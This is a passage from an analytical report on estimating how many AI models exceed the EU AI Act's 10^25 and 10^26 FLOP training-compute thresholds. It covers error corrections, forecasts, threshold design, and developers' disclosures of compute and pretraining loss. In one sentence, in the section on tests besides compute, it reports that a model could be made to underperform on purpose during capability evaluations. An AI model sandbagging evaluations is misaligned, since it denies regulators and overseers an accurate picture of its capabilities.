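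The expected count is valid even when the models' errors are correlated, but a range calculated by assuming independent errors is not. If the errors for the eight invented models were independent, the true number above 10^25 would usually be between two and five. But imputed estimates come from the same curves, so they can all be too high or too low at once. If the curves gave double the true compute for every model, only the last of the eight would be above 10^25.

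### Why estimates just above the threshold tend to be too high

The probabilities so far don't account for smaller models being more numerous. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, while Epoch's list has 33 above 10^25. Over that range, each tenfold rise in compute leaves about 32% as many models. So a model with an estimate just above 10^25 is more likely to be a smaller model whose compute was overestimated than a larger one whose compute was underestimated.

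Astronomers have the same problem when they count faint objects, and call it Eddington bias. *Eddington's Demon* (2017) describes how it affects galaxies. Because heavy galaxies are rarer, a galaxy with a given measured mass is more likely to be a lighter one measured too high than a heavier one measured too low. Measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, close to the 0.43 used here, cause a substantial bias. *Extremely deep 150 MHz source counts from the LoTSS Deep Fields* (2020) finds the same effect in counts of radio sources. When faint sources are more common, a survey is more likely to include a source below its detection limit than to miss one above it.

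For normal errors and a steady decline in numbers, the correction is simple. If each tenfold rise in compute leaves a fraction r of the models, the centre of the range of likely true values is below the estimate by:

σ² × ln(1/r)

With σ at 0.43 and r at 0.32, this reduction is 0.21 on the logarithmic scale, which divides each estimate by 1.6. An estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 becomes slightly less than 10^25, and its chance of being above the threshold falls from 68% to 49%. The chance falls from 54% to 35% for an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25, and from 90% to 79% for an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25. The expected count for the eight invented models drops from 3.7 to 2.5.

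The correction depends on how quickly the number of models declines as compute increases, which is uncertain. The figure of 324 is a minimum, and some of the 33 may not belong above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so raising the threshold tenfold would leave about half. At that rate, the 68% would fall only to 57%. The bias is stronger for a threshold near the largest models of the day. In mid-2025, only two of Epoch's estimates were above 10^26, compared with 33 above 10^25. A decline that steep would imply correcting an imputed estimate by more than a factor of three.

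The size of the error matters even more, because the formula squares it. A model with the high-precision label has an even chance of being above the threshold if its estimate is 1.2 × 10^25. With the speculative label, the estimate would have to be 8.8 × 10^25 for the same chance. Claude Sonnet 4, which Epoch lists at 5.0 × 10^25 with the speculative label, would have a 39% chance.

That is hard to believe for a model that Epoch thinks Anthropic may have scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 324 models are a poor comparison group because they include many from developers that could never have afforded a run of 10^25 operations. It is more natural to compare Claude Sonnet 4 with other recent models from the richest companies, a group in which small models are less dominant. The correction is better suited to a model from a little-known developer that a tracker has found through a leaderboard.

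Astronomers either correct each measurement before counting or count the uncorrected measurements and then adjust the totals. Both approaches require an assumption about the true distribution. Adjusting the totals seems better for a public tracker, because readers can trace each model's compute figure back to the evidence and redo the adjustment with a different assumption.

### What each decision rule gets wrong

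Engineers face a similar choice when they test products with imperfect instruments. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2012), from an international committee on measurement standards, explains how to decide whether an item meets a requirement. The guidance, also published by ISO/IEC (2012), recommends setting acceptance limits that balance the risk of accepting bad items against the risk of rejecting good ones. For compute thresholds, the two risks are counting a model that is below the threshold and missing one that is above it.

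The table applies four rules to the eight invented models, using the probabilities corrected for the greater number of small models.

| Rule | Models selected | Expected wrong inclusions | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate is at least 10^25 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| More likely than not to be above (over 50%) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Confidently above (at least 95%) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Not ruled out (at least 5%) | 8 | 5.5 | 0 |

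Selecting the models that are more likely than not to be above the threshold gives the fewest errors overall, 1.9 compared with 2.2 for the best-estimate rule. Without the correction, the two rules would select the same models. The more-likely-than-not rule is best for judging individual models, but it gives a poor total here. It selects one model when the expected number is 2.5, because it ignores the chance that each of the other seven is above the threshold.

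A public statistic should therefore use the expected count for its total, preferably with a range. The best-estimate rule is a reasonable substitute because it is easy to check and its two kinds of error can partly cancel out, though this isn't guaranteed. Epoch's count of 33 would be more informative if Epoch marked which models are clearly above the threshold, as it already marks the doubtful ones below it.

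Requiring high confidence makes sense for a public statement that a particular company has crossed the threshold, but the standard is hard to meet for closed models. An imputed estimate must be at least 5.1 × 10^25 to give a 95% chance that the model is above the threshold, or 8.3 × 10^25 after the correction. Of the seven estimates in the mid-2025 list that came mainly from test scores, only GPT-4.5's reached the lower figure, and none reached the higher one.

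A regulator deciding which companies to question first can accept many more wrong inclusions, because a developer can answer from its own records. The lowest probability that justifies an inquiry depends on the costs of the two errors:

minimum probability = cost of a needless inquiry / (cost of a needless inquiry + cost of missing a model)

If missing a model is ten times as bad as making a needless inquiry, the minimum probability that justifies an inquiry is one in eleven, or 9%. Seven of the eight invented models meet that minimum, including one estimated at only 5 × 10^24. A regulator at this stage should look at Epoch's list of 22 as well as the 33, and ask the developers of Kling and Seedance how much compute they used, whatever legal weight an outside estimate has later.

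## How many models are above the thresholds, and how fast the number grows

Epoch AI last published a total in mid-2025, when it counted 33 models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Two of them had estimates above 10^26. Forecasts from that spring imply more than 70 models above 10^25 and at least 20 above 10^26 by now, but the public data are too sparse to check this properly.

### Counts up to mid-2025

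Several of the earlier totals appear in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, who took them from Epoch's data.

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 | Kumar and Manning |
| July 2024 | 1 officially reported, at least 3 more estimated | None reported | Heim and Koessler |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 | Kumar and Manning |
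| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Epoch AI |

The counts use different conventions. Heim and Koessler considered only models available in the EU, and separated Inflection-2, whose developer had reported its compute, from models whose compute Epoch had estimated. They named GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 as examples and thought there might be "a handful more". The mid-2025 list also includes models with no compute estimate and one that was still in training.

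Some of the increase comes from better coverage of old models. At least 13 of the 33 had come out by the start of July 2024, so the true number at that time was well above the few that Heim and Koessler could name. But new models were also coming out quickly. Kumar and Manning cite an April 2025 Epoch announcement that developers had released six models at or above 10^25 FLOP in two months.

Two models were above 10^26 in both the April and mid-2025 counts, but they weren't the same two. The mid-2025 list has xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which wasn't released until May. Kumar and Manning don't name the two models they counted in April. GPT-4.5 is the most likely candidate for the one other than Grok-3, even though the mid-2025 list puts it below 10^26.

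### Who trained the 33 models

Twelve developers appear on the list. The table sorts their models by Epoch's confidence labels.

| Developer | Country | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Google | US | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | US | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Meta | US | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | US | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Inflection AI | US | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
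| Zhipu | China | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | France | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| NVIDIA | US | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | 14 | 10 | 33 |

US companies trained 26 of the models, or 79%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19, none of which has a high-precision estimate. All ten speculative entries are also theirs. The count is therefore least certain for the companies that contribute most to it. Counting only high-precision entries would leave nine models.

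At least three of the 33 models on the list (Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2) had published weights, so not all of them are closed. Some also may not count as systemic-risk models under the Act. Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 generate video, and Kumar and Manning consider it unclear whether such models are general-purpose in the Act's sense. They also point out that the Act doesn't cover models available only in other jurisdictions, such as China.

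Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 are still in their grace period. The models whose providers must comply now are therefore mostly newer ones, which the list doesn't include.

### What has happened to the list since

Epoch AI has stopped updating its list. In late November 2026, the page still gave a total of 33 models and included none released after mid-2025. Epoch has kept adding to the underlying database, which grew from over 3,500 models in April 2026 to over 3,700 in November.

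Anyone can download the database, which Epoch updates daily according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), and count the models listed above 10^25. That count would be too low because it would omit every model without a compute figure. It could leave out as many as 11 models that Epoch once counted: the eight that had no figure in mid-2025 and three that have none in its 2026 table. It would also leave out any newer closed model without an estimate.

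In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 isn't on the list of 33. Epoch has at some point placed four models above 10^26 FLOP, which are Grok 4, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 (on its revised estimate). This counts only models for which Epoch has given an estimate, so the true number may be higher.

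### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025. They start with all the compute that the world will use for AI and work down to individual models:

1. They project total AI compute. Past training data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while Romeo Dean, an AI forecaster, had estimated 3.4 times. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which yields 4.1 times a year, and acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.
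2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The remainder covers experiments, running models for users, and other work.
3. They assume that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, most typically about 16%. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020 and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of the compute, and models between ten and a hundred times smaller than the largest used 8.6%.
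5. They draw random models from each size range until the compute for that range runs out, and count those above each threshold. They repeat the whole process 1,000 times with different values.

The historical pattern is that each tenfold size range receives roughly ten times as much compute as the range below it. Its models are also about ten times larger, so every range ends up with roughly the same number of models. If the factor is exactly ten, the number of new models above a threshold in one year is approximately:

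N = (1 / s) × ln(M / C)

Here s is the largest model's share of that year's training compute, M is the largest model's compute, and C is the threshold. With s at 16%, there are about 14 models in each tenfold range of compute. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, there would be 24 new models above 10^25 and 10 above 10^26. If it used ten times as much, the numbers would be 39 and 24.

Any fixed threshold captures more models every year because the largest model moves further above it, leaving room for more models in between. If the largest model's training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. The cumulative total then grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the total above 10^25 nearly doubles in 2025 but grows by only 41% in 2028.

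They checked the method by applying it to 2020–2023, and all the observed counts fell within its 90% ranges. This is a fairly weak test, because they took the ranges for their main assumptions from much the same years. They also estimated 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch found, but for that year they fixed the size of the largest model at Epoch's imputed figure for GPT-4o.

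### Epoch's forecast

Epoch AI published its own projection a month later. It starts with the largest training run, whose size depends on the cost of the computing cluster, its performance per dollar, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the cost of the largest cluster rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030. Runs start at 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year. In this scenario, the compute of the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year.

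Epoch then projects how many notable models developers will release each year and how their sizes will compare with the largest. The median number of releases grows by 18% a year, to 162 in 2030. For the sizes, Epoch takes the distribution from 2010 to 2024 and adjusts it to match an assumed number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then draws random models from this distribution to get the counts.

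Two other scenarios show how much depends on these assumptions.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

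Epoch asked 13 of its staff to forecast two of the inputs, and chose scenarios that roughly agreed with the average answers. It also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity. The first version of the median scenario needed too much, so Epoch cut the assumed cost of the 2030 cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, when Epoch expects total AI capacity to be around 100 gigawatts. Epoch calls this "plausible but unlikely", which seems to overstate its plausibility.

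When Epoch used a similar method with data only up to 2022, its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five models across the four highest thresholds tested. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models.

### Why the forecasts differ

Epoch's forecast for "the start of 2027" can be compared directly with Kumar and Manning's for the end of 2026, because the dates are effectively the same. Epoch's other years in the table are also assumed to mean the start of the year. Brackets show Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges.

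| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch's median scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | Over 200 |

The two projections are close for the end of 2026 and diverge after that. Epoch AI has fewer models near the largest run, about seven in 2026 compared with Kumar and Manning's 15, but it assumes that developers release more models every year and that many of them are much smaller than the largest. As the largest run grows past 10^26, more of these mid-sized models also cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning keep the number in each size range roughly constant. They also cut the share of compute for training in 2027, which slows the growth of the largest run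 just as Epoch's total accelerates.

Epoch's forecast also counts each new training run only once, much as the Commission does. This should lower Epoch's total, so it can't explain why the total is higher.

Both forecasts probably leave out some models above 10^25 operations, mainly because they extrapolate only from models with compute estimates. In 2023, Epoch had estimates for only 44 of 70 notable base models. The forecasts also cover only notable models, but this matters less because any model that cost more than $1 million to train qualifies, and at recent prices a run of 10^25 operations costs many times that. The omissions should grow as the largest training runs move further above a threshold. Epoch thinks the full number of models could be at least four times its projection at sizes two to three orders of magnitude below the largest run. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 10^25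 will be about that far below the largest run by the end of 2028.

The totals overstate a regulator's workload in one respect, because they are cumulative and include models that developers have since withdrawn. The yearly additions may be a better guide. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 was on track when Epoch's list stopped. Their medians were 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, which implies about 34 in mid-2025, and Epoch had 33. The total rose by nine in the first half of 2025. At that rate, it would now be about 60, which is below the median of 77 but within the forecast's range. Nobody has published a count that could confirm this.

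The forecasts for 10^26 look too high. Epoch has placed only four models above that threshold, while the forecasts' medians are 24 and about 30. Missing estimates must explain part of the gap, since closed developers have released many models since mid-2025. But even the low ends of the forecasts, 10 and 12, exceed Epoch's count by at least six models. Anthropic, one of the companies most able to train at that scale, has said most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26.

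The training compute of the largest run also seems to have grown more slowly than Epoch projected. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. If compute had grown 4.6 times a year from there, the largest run would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. The largest run that Epoch knew of in September 2026 was still Grok 4, which used about a quarter of that amount. A developer may well have trained something larger without publishing enough for an estimate.

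A chip shortage is probably not the reason. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling. These are roughly the growth rates that Kumar and Manning assumed for total compute.

The assumption that 40% of compute goes into training released models is more doubtful. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said companies need to run such experiments before committing to a long, costly training run. Grok 4 shows the risk of scaling up without them. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but assessments didn't find it much better than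 smaller models such as GPT-5.

Under the formula, if the share were 10% instead of 40%, the largest run would be four times smaller and there would be about nine fewer new models above 10^26 each year. That is about half of the 17 that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for 2026. The true total above 10^26 is probably near the bottom of the forecast ranges, and could be below them.

Slower growth would delay the increase in the count without stopping it. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will need either more capacity to handle a fixed threshold or a threshold that changes over time. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models as another option.

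### Raising the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) mentions changing the value or adding further thresholds. The Act contains no formula for either.

Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, they argue that a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Using it to track a fixed level of capability becomes harder over time because algorithms keep improving.

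Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models exceed 10^26 at the end of 2026, almost the same as the 23 above 10^25 at the end of 2024. The match is equally close for 2027 and 2025, and for 2028 and 2026. If the aim is to cover 10 to 20 new models a year, 10^26 would do so in 2026 but would already be too low in 2027. If growth above 10^26 is slower than forecast, the higher threshold would remain suitable for longer.

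Heim and Koessler show why people could disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But they also bring more start-ups and universities within its scope, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips only widen the scope. They don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations any safer, so a regulator that raises the threshold because chips are cheaper accepts more risk to reduce the regulatory burden. The Act lists hardware efficiency as a reason for changing the threshold, which Heim and Koessler suspect reflects a misunderstanding.

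They accept better reasons for raising the threshold. Regulators might learn that models of a given size are less dangerous than they feared, or society might get better at coping with them. The Act also supports raising it, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced" models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced at any given time. On that reading, the threshold has to rise as the most advanced models improve, even if older models remain as dangerous as they were.

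### A threshold that follows the largest model

A legislator could also tie the threshold to the compute of the largest model, an option Heim and Koessler describe. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold at a tenth of that compute would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. These medians fall within the target of 10 to 20, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35.

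Kumar and Manning note that this design makes sense only if the danger depends on how a model compares with the frontier. If the danger depends on absolute capability, a model shouldn't escape regulation just because a rival has trained a bigger one. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators adjust a moving threshold as they learn more about the risks.

The threshold would also be hard to set in practice for closed models, because it would depend on a figure that the developer of the largest model may not publish, and an error in estimating that figure could triple the count. The largest model on Epoch's mid-2025 list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and six of the models with estimates exceed that. But the estimate for Grok-3 could be three times too high, even with a high-precision label. The threshold would then be about 1.5 × 10^25, and 19 models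 would exceed it.

A regulator with developers' own figures could avoid most of this error. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator sets the threshold from the largest existing model and applies it for the next three months. If the regulator published the threshold, a company would know it before starting to train, but anyone could also multiply it by ten to get the largest model's compute.

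### Tests besides compute

Some critics want regulation to rely less on compute. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models, and may not reliably capture the level of risk. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but asks for an optional test based on capabilities. It concedes that benchmarks alone would not give companies legal certainty, because models quickly master them and new benchmarks replace them.

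Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities indicate risk better than compute does. But they note that evaluations are expensive, that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, and that a developer could make its model underperform on purpose. A regulator also can't evaluate a model that doesn't exist yet. So they would keep compute as the first filter and use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The number of models above the threshold would then keep growing, but fewer of them would face the heaviest duties.

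A threshold could also be based on the number of users. Under Annex XIII of the Act, a model is already presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A user threshold would cover a popular model that used little compute, but it can't be applied before release. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published two outside studies, one on identifying high-impact capabilities and one on a model's reach.

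The American states address the worry about small companies with a revenue test. A start-up that can afford 10^26 operations only because chips have become cheaper still avoids the heavier duties, so the states have less need to raise their threshold to protect small firms. But revenue has little to do with danger, and a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a very capable model. The test also reduces only the number of companies with full duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would easily exceed the revenue limit, and they trained more than half of the models on Epoch's list.

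The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, proposes to keep the present threshold and add a higher one, above which the law would presume "severe systemic risk". Developers of models above the higher threshold would have to limit dangerous capabilities during training and prevent hazardous weights from spreading before release. The strictest rules would apply to few models at first, but more would cross the higher threshold over time, as has happened with the lower one. The Commission can add a threshold by delegated act, but Article 51(3) doesn't mention new duties, so the full proposal would probably need new legislation.

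### The Commission in 2026

As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold, but it has been enforcing the existing rules. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

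Even if the Commission adopted a higher threshold this month, the Parliament and the Council would normally have until March 2027 to object. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about ten more models will pass 10^25 by then.

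## How estimates compare with developers' disclosures, and which models have none

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates, because developers of closed models seldom disclose anything about training compute. The most useful disclosure so far came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, but gave no figure for any individual model.

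### What Anthropic disclosed

The statement is part of Kaplan's post on pretraining loss. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the post as adding that in many cases the models "used considerably less". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point on X that day about most of "the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, McCandlish then clarified that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning.

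That clarification makes the comparison with California's threshold fair, since SB 53 names the same stages. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, reports that Kaplan listed synthetic data among the things that still take a great deal of compute, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic included the compute used to generate that data in each model's total. The EU's guidelines would count it if the data were private, so the same models could have higher totals in Europe.

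"Most" also allows exceptions, most likely the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, using more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. The outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos could therefore still be right. Nesov thinks the Opus models below 10^26 are probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the statement covers it only by extension.

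The majority also includes smaller models such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are unsurprisingly below 10^26. McCandlish's remark about the frontier means they aren't the only models below that threshold, but he didn't name the ones he meant.

The statement gives no lower limit, so it doesn't directly establish which Claude models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it would cover more Claude models. That reasoning holds only if some Claude models fall between the two thresholds.

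Kaplan also predicted, according to 机器之心, that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. He attributes this to algorithmic progress. If he is right, the number of models above 10^26 could stop reflecting the number of highly capable ones, and the forecasts for that threshold, which don't model this effect, would be too high.

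### Where Nesov's estimate went wrong

Nesov estimated that the Opus 4.x models were initially trained with about 3 × 10^26 operations, using 8-bit numbers, and published a revision after Anthropic's statement. The last row of the table gives the result of the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, with his inputs.

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
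| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chip utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Size of the training cluster, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov assumes that a developer trains a larger model on proportionally more data, so compute grows with the square of model size. Cutting the size from 650 to 450 billion parameters therefore reduces the compute by a factor of 2.1, and halving the tokens per parameter reduces it by another factor of two. Either change alone would leave the estimate at about 1.5 × 10^26, still above the threshold.

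The number format doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the hardware side of the estimate. Half as many H100s running for the same time, with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, would perform a quarter of the operations. Nesov had expected Anthropic to use 8-bit numbers partly because of Nvidia's plans for its Rubin chips, which process 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, compared with the usual two times on older chips.

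The utilisation figure is for serving users, not training. Nesov checks a model's size against Anthropic's profit margins, since a larger model costs more to run for each word it produces. That cost is roughly proportional to active parameters divided by utilisation, so a model with 650 billion at 65% utilisation costs about the same to serve, within 15%, as one with 450 billion at 40%. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic's chips achieve higher utilisation than they probably do, and so inferred too large a model.

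If the Opus 4.x models are among the majority, Anthropic's statement shows that the original total was at least three times too high, but not which of these assumptions was wrong. Nesov also considers a model half the original size, served at about 30% utilisation. With the original 120 tokens per parameter, that model would have needed 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as his preferred revision. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the total, and that figure alone wouldn't let outsiders distinguish the two revisions.

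The revision also changed estimates for models that the statement may not cover. Nesov now expects Anthropic's next large model to need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, where he had previously expected 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit numbers. Anthropic has delayed that model's pretraining until January 2027. Nesov also estimates that the algorithmic improvements that became available in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. If Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a new model could therefore match it with 10^26, the US threshold.

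### Claude Opus 4 and other possible checks

Epoch AI's speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is harder to test because Anthropic released the model in May 2025 and the statement covers only 2026. Later Opus models may have needed less compute because of better algorithms, in which case their training compute is weak evidence of how much Opus 4 used.

There is still some reason to lower the figure. McCandlish's broader complaint was that people overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Nesov's revised total for Opus 4.x is also about half of Epoch's figure for Opus 4, although it is within Epoch's probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If Opus 4 was below 10^26, only three of the four models that Epoch has placed above that threshold would remain there.

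The table compares outside estimates with the available disclosures.

| Model | Outside estimate (FLOP) | Relevant disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic said it was not a 10^26 model | Consistent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | None for 2025 models | Untested |
| Claude Opus 4.x | 3 × 10^26 | Most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 | Probably at least three times too high |
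| Claude Mythos | 1.3 × 10^27 | The same statement, to which Mythos may be an exception | Untested |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, later 3.8 × 10^26 | Lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o | Supports a bigger run, but not a particular size |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Statements by xAI and Elon Musk | No independent test, since Epoch used them in the estimate |

If the revisions are more accurate, the two estimates that changed most were wrong in opposite directions. Epoch's first figure for GPT-4.5, which came from test scores, was about six times too low, while Nesov's for Opus 4.x was about four times too high. A tracker therefore can't correct its closed-model figures by raising or lowering them all. Test scores led to an underestimate for a model that performed poorly for its compute, while assumptions about size and hardware led to overestimates for models that performed well for theirs.

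### What pretraining loss reveals about compute

OpenAI made a different kind of disclosure on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that drawback.

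A lower loss means the model predicts text better. The figures below and the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index come from 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unknown to Anthropic |

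GPT-4.5's loss is clearly lower than GPT-4o's, which fits the view that OpenAI trained it on a much larger scale. But converting a loss into compute requires a scaling law for the particular training recipe and test data. In the simplest kind, the loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is a small positive number. The ratio of two models' compute is then:

C2 / C1 = (L1 / L2)^(1/α)

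L1 and L2 are the two models' losses. For illustration, if α is 0.05, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 implies that GPT-4.5 used 1.9 times as much compute. If α is 0.014, it implies 9.5 times as much. The first ratio is close to that between Epoch's original estimates for the two models, and the second is close to the ratio using the revised estimate for GPT-4.5. The loss data therefore can't show which estimate is right unless OpenAI also publishes α, and even then the formula assumes that the algorithms stayed the same.

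They clearly didn't stay the same in 2026. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an independent AI evaluator, that OpenAI's loss has fallen between four and ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Under the simple law, if compute normally grows fourfold a year, it would have to grow 256-fold a year (4^4) for the loss to fall four times as fast. No company can add chips that quickly, so most of the acceleration must have come from better algorithms, better data, or training data that more closely resembles the test. The last is a real possibility because OpenAI measures loss on its own code.

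A developer can also change the loss without changing the compute much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include adjusting how the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) declines at the end of training, or adding a second training objective. Outsiders also can't directly compare Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, because Anthropic and OpenAI test on different data.

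Loss also doesn't reflect the compute used for reinforcement learning, which the EU and California count. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed while the capability score rose by 22 points. The figures can't show how much compute OpenAI used to achieve that gain.

The loss data offer evidence about which releases share a pretraining run. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have separate rows on Epoch's mid-2025 list, but their nearly identical losses suggest that OpenAI built the reasoning models o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. If so, all three are one model under the European Commission's guidelines, and there is stronger evidence that o1 and o3 are above 10^25.

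Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have separate rows, both with a loss of 0.279. If they share a run as well, Epoch's total of 33 would fall to 30 under the Commission's convention. This correction is only likely, because separate runs with the same recipe could produce the same losses.

Nesov thinks both companies now often continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting again. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 have losses of 0.250, 0.248 and 0.237, which is compatible with that guess. If he is right, the three releases count as one model under EU law, and its training-compute total grows with each update.

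### The missing figures

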